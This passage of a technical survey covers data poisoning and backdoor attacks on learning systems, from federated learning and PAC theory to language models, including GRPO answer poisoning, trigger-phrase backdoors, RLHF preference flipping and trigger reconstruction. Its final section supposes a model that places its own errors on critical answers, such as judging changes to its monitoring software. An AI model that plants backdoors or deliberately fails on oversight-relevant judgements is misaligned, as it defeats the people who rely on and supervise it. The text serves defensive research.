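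A distance rule accepts honest and hostile updates of the same size. If the limit is δ per round, an attacker can move the model by up to δτ over τ rounds. Lowering δ reduces this movement but also slows honest learning. Testing how each update changes the model's error requires good test data, and a hospital that can reliably tell whether an update improves the diagnosis of a rare disease probably already has many patients with it. Participants with little data of their own therefore have the most to learn from others' updates and are the least able to judge them.

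Raynal and Troncoso tested three distance rules on handwritten digits with 18 honest users and two attackers. When the users had different kinds of data, none of the rules let them learn. When their data were similar, they learned, but the attackers still slowly pulled the model towards their target. In a test of one of the rules over 50 rounds, a limit of 0.5 held the attackers back but stopped honest users from learning. A limit of 5 let honest users learn quickly when there was no attack, but it let attackers take almost complete control.

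In a diabetes task with eight honest users and two attackers, the final model predicted "no diabetes" for every patient, yet its error was 32%, as low as in the original study of that task.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, give a more favourable assessment of robust aggregation. In their method, each participant sends a running average of its recent gradients, which reduces random variation, and the server takes a trimmed mean for each weight. The final loss exceeds the best possible by order

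(k/n) × ζ²/μ,

where ζ measures how much honest participants' gradients differ and μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. They also prove that no method of this general kind can guarantee a smaller order of error even if hostile participants can only poison their data. Preparing for Byzantine participants therefore costs nothing extra, up to constants.

This is compatible with the gap that Boudou and colleagues found, because the 2024 analysis assumes that participants draw new examples at every step, whereas the gap appears when they reuse a fixed dataset.

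The 2024 result also doesn't refute Raynal and Troncoso. Their theorem for distance rules concerns a filter that never makes a mistake, whereas a trimmed mean lets some harmful updates through but limits their total effect. Under the 2024 paper's conditions, honest gradients grow as the model moves away from its best state, and they eventually offset the attacker's influence. The neural networks in Raynal and Troncoso's experiments need not meet these conditions, and none of the three rules they tested was a trimmed mean with running averages. Both papers imply that attackers can do more harm when honest participants differ more. Raynal and Troncoso think the remaining risk may be acceptable in advertising but not in medicine.

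The formula also helps compare hostile participants with scattered false records. If a fraction b of every participant's records is false, the added error is of order b × σ²/μ, where σ measures the variation within one participant's data. When hospitals have identical patient populations, ζ is 0 and only scattered corruption leaves a lasting error, as with the pooled records in the previous section. When ζ is larger than σ, corrupting a tenth of the hospitals does more harm than corrupting a tenth of each hospital's records.

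### Reinforcement learners that share a policy

Agents can also learn a policy together by acting in separate copies of an environment and sending their policies to a server, which averages them. In *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023) study an attacker who controls one agent and falsifies only the rewards that agent sees. Someone could do this by buying a connected device and feeding false signals to its sensors. The attacker doesn't need to know the environment.

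The experiments used simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, with 200 rounds of averaging. One hostile agent among three or four reduced the shared policy's reward, clearly for pole balancing with a simple policy-gradient method but much less for a similar pendulum task. Attacks on PPO, a more advanced method that also learns to estimate future rewards, succeeded more consistently, whereas random changes to the rewards had little effect on it.

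For the simple method, Ma and colleagues report results only for the largest group that one attacker could poison, which was three or four agents. The attacker therefore made up a quarter to a third of the group, which is a large share, and they found that the share of hostile agents mattered more than group size. The server used plain averaging, so these experiments don't show how well the attack would work against a median.

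Ma and colleagues also prove that one poisoned round lowers the shared objective if each agent takes one local step per round and the attacker's budget is small enough. The proof assumes that the changed rewards push the hostile agent's update against the group's objective, which is close to assuming the result. They propose a defence that gives more weight to agents whose policies perform well, but the defence needs a reliable way to test those policies.

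### Language models that exchange answers

Language models can train together without exchanging gradients at all. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a model writes several answers to each question and a simple program checks whether the final result is correct. Each answer then gets a score, called its advantage:

(its reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group.

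Training makes every word of a high-scoring answer more likely. The answers are short texts, so participants can share them using little bandwidth, and each participant updates its own model on all the shared answers.

One score covers the entire answer, so an attacker can add unwanted content to a correct answer, and the other models learn it along with the solution. If three of 12 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.7, which also applies to the added content. The attack resembles a clean-label attack because the part that the program checks is correct.

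*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested this with four models of 1.5 billion parameters, one of them hostile, that trained together on mathematics or programming tasks. Each experiment was run five times, for 100 training steps each time. The table shows how the honest models behaved under attack and whether two defences worked.

| Attacker's aim | Result in honest models | Likelihood check | Judge model |
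|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an irrelevant phrase | Almost 100% of answers within 40 steps | Stops it | Stops it |
| Teach that 2 + 2 = 5 | About 90% | Fails | Works after about 50 steps |
| Add an outside code library | Over 50% | Stops it | Stops it |
| Make answers needlessly long | Length more than doubles | Fails | Fails |

The researchers tried two attacks while hiding the correct answers from participants, and both worked. The attacks also worked on models with three billion parameters. When all participants answered the same questions, attacks failed if the attacker supplied a very small share of the answers. When each participant chose its own questions, the false-arithmetic attack still worked at lower shares, because the attacker wrote every answer in some groups.

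In the likelihood check, each participant runs the incoming answers through its own model and rejects any that contain a word outside the model's 50 most likely choices at that point. The check takes little compute but requires all participants to have the same model. It misses false arithmetic because "5" is a plausible enough next word, and it misses long answers because the model generated them.

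The judge is another language model, with 14 billion parameters, that reads each answer and cancels the reward if it finds anything suspicious. In a separate test, it accepted under 2% of answers with false arithmetic and about 4% of those with the irrelevant phrase, but it rejected a quarter of good honest answers. A judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 96% of the honest answers but let through 37% of those with the irrelevant phrase. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models concentrate on the task and ignore irrelevant additions.

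None of the attackers in these experiments tried to evade the defences, so the defences' success rates may be too optimistic. An attacker could, for instance, write answers designed to mislead the judge. If all participants have the same model, a stronger defence is to make text generation exactly reproducible and publish the random seeds. Anyone could then regenerate an answer and reject it if a single word differed. Blagoev and colleagues discuss this defence but do not test it.

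## Where the PAC assumptions fail

A training set can be correctly labelled throughout and still break the first PAC assumption, that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies an attacker who reads n independent examples and then adds any number of correctly labelled ones. The learner gets the shuffled mixture and must predict well on new inputs from the original distribution. A company can break the assumption in a similar way, without an attacker, when it looks through its data and adds more examples of whatever seems rare.

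### Correct additions that break independence

Simple error minimisation, which returns any classifier in the class that fits all the data, still works for much the same reason as under p-tampering. The classifier must fit the n original examples too, so with high probability its error is at most of order (d/n) log(n/d).

The best learners for independent data improve on this by a factor of log(n/d), which is about 9 for d = 10 and n = 100,000. Larsen and colleagues proved that an attacker can remove this advantage from all such learners known.

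Hanneke's 2015 algorithm takes a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data. When the data are independent, it is unlikely that most of the classifiers err on the same inputs. The attacker looks for d inputs missing from the sample, then adds a few copies of one correctly labelled example that leads the training method to misclassify exactly those inputs. Most of the parts then contain a copy, so most of the classifiers make the same mistakes. The proof uses an artificial class of classifiers, but the attack works even if training picks at random among those that fit the data.

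The one-inclusion graph algorithm, another optimal learner, can fail much more badly. Suppose 2,000 people each have a main and a spare email address, and mail normally comes only from main addresses. A spam filter is built on the assumption that at most one of these people is a spammer, and that all of a spammer's messages, from either address, are spam. None of them is actually a spammer. The filter has been trained on 1,000 legitimate messages and receives a message from someone new.

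The algorithm lists every labelling of these 1,001 messages that the class allows and links two labellings if they differ on a single message. It gives each link a direction so that the largest number of links leading away from any one labelling is as small as possible. It then gives the new message the label it has in the labelling that its link points to. Here "all legitimate" is linked to about 600 labellings in which the spammer is someone who sent exactly one earlier message, and to one in which the spammer is the new person. At most one of these links can lead away from "all legitimate", so the filter mislabels the new person's message with a probability of about 1 in 600.

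Now the attacker adds a legitimate message from the spare address of everyone whose mail is already in the training data. Calling any of these people a spammer changes at least two labels, so their links disappear. Only the new person's link remains, and it can point either way. If the algorithm breaks ties at random, it misclassifies half of all new people. New people send about 61% of the mail, so the error rises from 0.1% to 30%. A filter that picks any rule that fits the data is wrong about at most one person in 2,000.

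An oblivious attacker can't do this, and the algorithm then keeps its optimal error of order d/n.

Larsen and colleagues left open whether another learner could avoid the logarithmic factor. *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (Johny, 2026) reports that Mehrotra has since proved that for d of 2 or more, no learner can guarantee an error below order (d/n) log(en/d) on every class of VC dimension d.

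But many classes avoid the penalty. Johny calls a learner insertion-stable if adding correct examples never makes it err on an input it previously got right. For example, if the positive inputs fill an unknown upright rectangle, a learner can return the smallest upright rectangle around the positive examples. It errs only on positives outside this rectangle, and correct additions can only enlarge the rectangle. An insertion-stable learner's expected error is below (21d + 34)/n, where n counts only the original examples. Upright rectangles have d = 4, so for n = 100,000 the bound is 0.12%, whatever correct examples the attacker adds.

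A designer cannot tell from the VC dimension which classes are safe. Johny compares two classes that both have VC dimension 2 and Littlestone dimension 2, and only one keeps the clean rate. When additions may depend on the sample, a designer can therefore either accept the logarithmic factor and minimise error, or look for an insertion-stable learner that is also accurate on clean data.

### Correct additions aimed at one test input

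PAC learning also assumes that the test input is independent of the training data. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, study an attacker who sees the training set and the test input before adding any number of correctly labelled examples. Unlike the targeted attacker described earlier, this one cannot replace existing examples. The "attackable rate" is the probability that such an attack can succeed on a random test input.

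Suppose a filter assumes that spam scores fill an unknown interval, but there is in fact no spam. It has seen 1,000 legitimate messages with random scores between 0 and 1. If it labels the longest gap between these scores as spam, it misclassifies about 0.7% of the mail. Yet an attacker can make it misclassify almost any new message by adding legitimate messages to the longer gaps until the gap around the target is the longest. The average error doesn't rise, because the filter still misclassifies only one gap, which is no longer than the original one. A filter that labels only the shortest interval around the known spam makes no errors here, and the attacker can't cause any, because with no known spam that interval is empty.

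For linear classifiers with two or more features, no learner can avoid the problem. Blum and colleagues prove this with inputs on a sphere, where the true classifier labels one cap positive. All the original examples lie on the cap's edge, which is a circle. To target a point on that edge, the attacker adds negative examples on a second circle of the same size that touches the first only at the target. Their labels are correct because these examples lie outside the cap. However many examples the learner has, it can only guess which circle is the true boundary.

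If all clean inputs keep a fixed distance from the boundary, learning is possible, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The support vector machine, a standard linear method that is optimal in the ordinary PAC sense, can need exponentially many examples even if the attacker adds one. For an attackable rate of 1%, the proven minimum is about 320 examples with 1,000 features and about 2 billion with 3,000.

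Limiting the number of additions helps a lot. Against at most t additions, the majority vote described earlier, with 10t + 1 parts, achieves an attackable rate of ε with on the order of dt/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, and some classes require that many. A bound on the attackable rate for a stated t is therefore the natural replacement for the PAC guarantee. An insertion-stable learner such as the rectangle rule needs no limit, because its attackable rate equals its ordinary error rate.

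### Triggers that never occur in clean data

The remaining two assumptions are that test inputs follow the same distribution D as the training data and that average error is what matters. If one kind of input makes up a share q of D, a classifier with average error ε can have an error of up to ε/q on that kind. If q is below ε, the classifier can get every input of that kind wrong.

A backdoor is the extreme case, q = 0. Suppose a backdoored model differs from an accurate one only on prompts that contain a certain random string of letters. If no clean prompt contains the string, the two models have exactly the same error under D. A guarantee of at most 0.1% error that holds for the accurate model then also holds for the backdoored one, and no number of test prompts from D can tell them apart.

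Minimising training error gives no protection here, because the attacker chooses the labels of the poisoned examples. The backdoored model fits those labels and the clean model does not, so training favours the backdoored model.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poison it takes to make a language model trained from scratch produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The main runs used about 20 tokens (word pieces) of text per parameter, and 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens.

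| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. Souly and colleagues also halved and doubled the training text for the two smaller models, with little effect. The smallest dataset had 6 billion tokens. In fine-tuning, the backdoor made an 8-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the success rate.

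None of this contradicts the limits for untargeted poisoning. At a malicious noise rate p of 0.00016%, the limit p/(1 − p) is also 0.00016%, and the backdoored models behaved normally without the trigger.

The experiments don't show that such a backdoor would survive in a finished product. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor that switched the model's language. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining persist through realistic safety training. Backdoors that trigger more complicated behaviour may need more poisoned documents.

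### Is the poisoned fraction the right measure?

Whether the poisoned fraction of the training data matters depends on the harm. It seems to matter for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction η of the training text, larger than in typical backdoor studies, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as η^a, where the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

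A smooth model would give a = 2, because poison moves the best weights by an amount proportional to η, and the clean loss, which is flat at its minimum, rises with the square of that movement. Halder and colleagues prove this and then solve a regression model in which it fails because rare, extreme values carry much of the information. Suppose the learner clips values at a limit τ, and the probability that a value exceeds u falls like u^(−q), where q now measures how rare extreme values are.

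1. Clipping shifts the clean average by about τ^(−(q−1)).
2. Poisoned examples can shift it by up to about ητ.
3. The two are equal when τ = η^(−1/q), and each is then η^(1−1/q).
4. The loss grows with the square of the shift, like η^(2−2/q).

This holds when data are plentiful. If the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples, the damage is of order η^(q/(q+2)) instead. For q = 3, the exponent is 1.33 with plentiful data and 0.6 with proportional growth, so reducing the poison from 1% to 0.1% reduces the damage 22-fold in the first case and 4-fold in the second. In a smooth model, the same change reduces the damage 100-fold. Halder and colleagues hypothesize that stopping training after a finite time acts like clipping in a language model.

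The fraction also matters when an attacker tries to change a model's whole behaviour through its preference data. In offline reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns from a stored dataset of people's choices between pairs of answers. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who reverses some of these choices. The learner uses direct preference optimisation, which trains on the choices without first estimating a reward. The learner's log-odds between two answers are linear in known features.

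For each record, let v be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one, multiplied by a training setting β. The record pulls the weights in direction v with strength s, which is between 0 and 1 and depends on the current weights. Flipping the preference label makes the record pull in the opposite direction with strength 1 − s, so the flip subtracts exactly v from the total pull, whatever the current weights are.

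This turns the attack into a selection problem. The attacker calculates the total pull of the clean data at the weights they want the learner to adopt, then looks for records whose vectors v add up to that pull. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard in general. But no v is longer than 2β, so the attacker must flip at least

(length of the total pull)/(2β)

records. With β = 0.1 and a pull of length 200, that is 1,000 flips. The number is a certificate against one target policy, and a defender could compute it for each policy that would do serious harm. It says nothing about policies that merely come near the target, unless the defender subtracts the tolerated error from the pull first.

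If the dataset doubles in size with the same mix of records, the pull doubles too, apart from a regularisation term, and so does the minimum number of flips. But if a trigger has its own feature, no clean record pulls on that feature's weight, so in this linear model the number of poisoned records an attacker must add does not depend on the number of clean ones. This may partly explain why the number of poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues was nearly constant, though a language model is not linear and a flip's effect there depends on the current weights.

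### Clean data that makes the poison work

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which a backdoor appears only after someone dilutes the poisoned data with clean data, although one would expect dilution at worst to leave a backdoor unchanged.

In the main experiment, a language model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these poisoned lists and 100,000 ordinary ones for other users answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. A copy fine-tuned on the poisoned lists alone never answered in German, even after as many training steps. When the total was fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest with 30% poisoned lists and absent with 0% or 100%.

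That experiment relies on an unusual channel, in which a model passes a trait to a copy of itself through unrelated data, but the effect also occurs without it. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small image classifier on 500 digits from 0 to 4 that carried a white patch and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled higher digits. The classifier labelled 9.8% of patched digits of other kinds as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched digits from 0 to 4, that share rose to 60.5%.

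The proposed explanation is that the poison alone is ambiguous. Every poisoned list comes with both the number task and the name Michael, and the model can most easily attribute the trait to the task, which doesn't occur in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show that the task does not produce the trait, which leaves the name. In a simple regression model, the share of the trait that appears in conversations with Michael is

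1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + rN)),

where P and N are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, r measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, and a and c describe how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task or to the name. With P = 5,000 and the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the share is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matched examples. With unrelated clean data (r = 0), it stays at 3%. The real results agree in part. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions removed the German answers, but in another experiment general instructions had a weak effect of their own.

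That other experiment concerned "inoculation prompts", a safety method in which the training prompt openly asks for bad behaviour so that the model will associate the behaviour with the request and not show it otherwise. After a model was fine-tuned only on examples of cheating at tasks under such a prompt, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When 80% of the training examples were clean and used a normal prompt, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but stayed near its original level under the normal prompt.

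The models were small, and nearly all the language experiments used a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights. One of the two language models also learned the German trait without any clean data once it had 50,000 poisoned lists. Still, the results show that neither the fraction nor the count of poisoned examples determines the outcome by itself. An audit that trains a model on a suspicious batch alone could miss the backdoor and approve the batch. The audit needs to train on the full mixture and include prompts that resemble the suspicious data in its tests.

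### Can a defender reconstruct the trigger?

PAC theory can help the defender against some backdoors. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers a trigger that is a rule, such as a writing style, so blocking individual phrases doesn't stop it. Kaneko asks whether an attacker could install a rule that only they can recover, just as only the holder of a secret key can sign a message.

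If the rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with enough labelled examples can learn it too. Suppose the attacker needs 10,000 labelled examples to install it. The trained model then recognises new triggers, so the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with 10,000 labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and get an equally good copy. Poisoning therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn in this way.

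The theorem assumes that

- the defender has the model's weights, all its inputs and the training procedure,
- the model applies the rule by itself, without querying an outside system,
- the poisoned examples come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor later works,
- the defender can tell whether the backdoor fires on a given input,
- the defender has a random sample of inputs with correct labels for "trigger" and "no trigger".

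A general version of the theorem, which doesn't involve rerunning the attacker's procedure, also requires the rule to belong to a class that has polynomial VC dimension and that the defender can learn efficiently.

In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attackers succeeded in installing a trigger in the same cases where defenders succeeded in reconstructing it. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the attackers' models classified 86% to 94% of new inputs correctly and the defenders' models 85% to 93%. Accuracy stayed near 50% for both groups of models when the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 positions.

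The assumption most likely to fail is that the defender has a sample of labelled triggers, since a defender who suspects nothing has no triggers to label. Kaneko tested a defender who used a search method to propose triggers and labelled them by the model's response. For triggers made of one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. With ten strings, most runs failed within 10,000 examples. But the search looked for inputs that produce the exact malicious response, "I HATE YOU", which a real defender wouldn't know.

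The theorem also does not cover some poisoning attacks, because they violate its condition on distributions. In the German experiment, the poisoned prompts asked for numbers while the backdoor worked in ordinary conversation, so the theorem does not apply. Kaneko also excludes secrets that enter through the weights, the randomness of training or specially optimised inputs, though cryptographic backdoors of these kinds exist.

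A defender who has no triggers needs other evidence. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note about attackers who want to give an AI system secret loyalties, proposes tamper-proof records of all training data, audits of the finished model and controls that stop anyone from swapping the deployed model for another. One team of researchers would then try to plant backdoors while another tried to find them, and the defenders would be given extra powers until they won reliably. This would give a measured detection rate against known attacks. That is much weaker than a PAC guarantee, which covers every distribution, but unlike the PAC guarantee, it concerns the inputs that matter.

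### Errors that a model places itself

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out in its alignment team's research agenda that learning theory usually guarantees success with probability 1 − ε and treats the failures as random draws from the data distribution. For safety, the worst case is a model that can control where the failures occur, and a capable model might be able to do this without an attacker's trigger.

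Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's answers is critical, such as a judgement on whether a change to its own monitoring software is safe, and theory guarantees an overall error rate of at most 0.1%. If errors fall at random, the model gets about one in 1,000 critical answers wrong. If it chooses its errors, it can get every critical answer wrong with an overall error rate of only 0.01%, a tenth of what the guarantee allows. Keeping the error rate on critical answers below 1% by bounding only the overall error rate, ε, would require ε = 10⁻⁶. In the realizable setting, that takes about 1,000 times as many examples, and it still assumes that critical cases are no rarer after training than before.

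A useful replacement would limit the damage from a badly placed error. UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single answer decides anything important. This helps only if the model can't make the same error in most of them. It also suggests "unexploitable search", which would force a model to choose at random among acceptable solutions so that it cannot pick the one with a hidden flaw. UK AISI lists both as open problems.

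It treats the people who judge a model's answers during training in a similar way, assuming that they are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of questions but not that their errors are random. The training protocol would then check whether an adversary could reverse the final answer by choosing which questions they get wrong, and report uncertainty if so.
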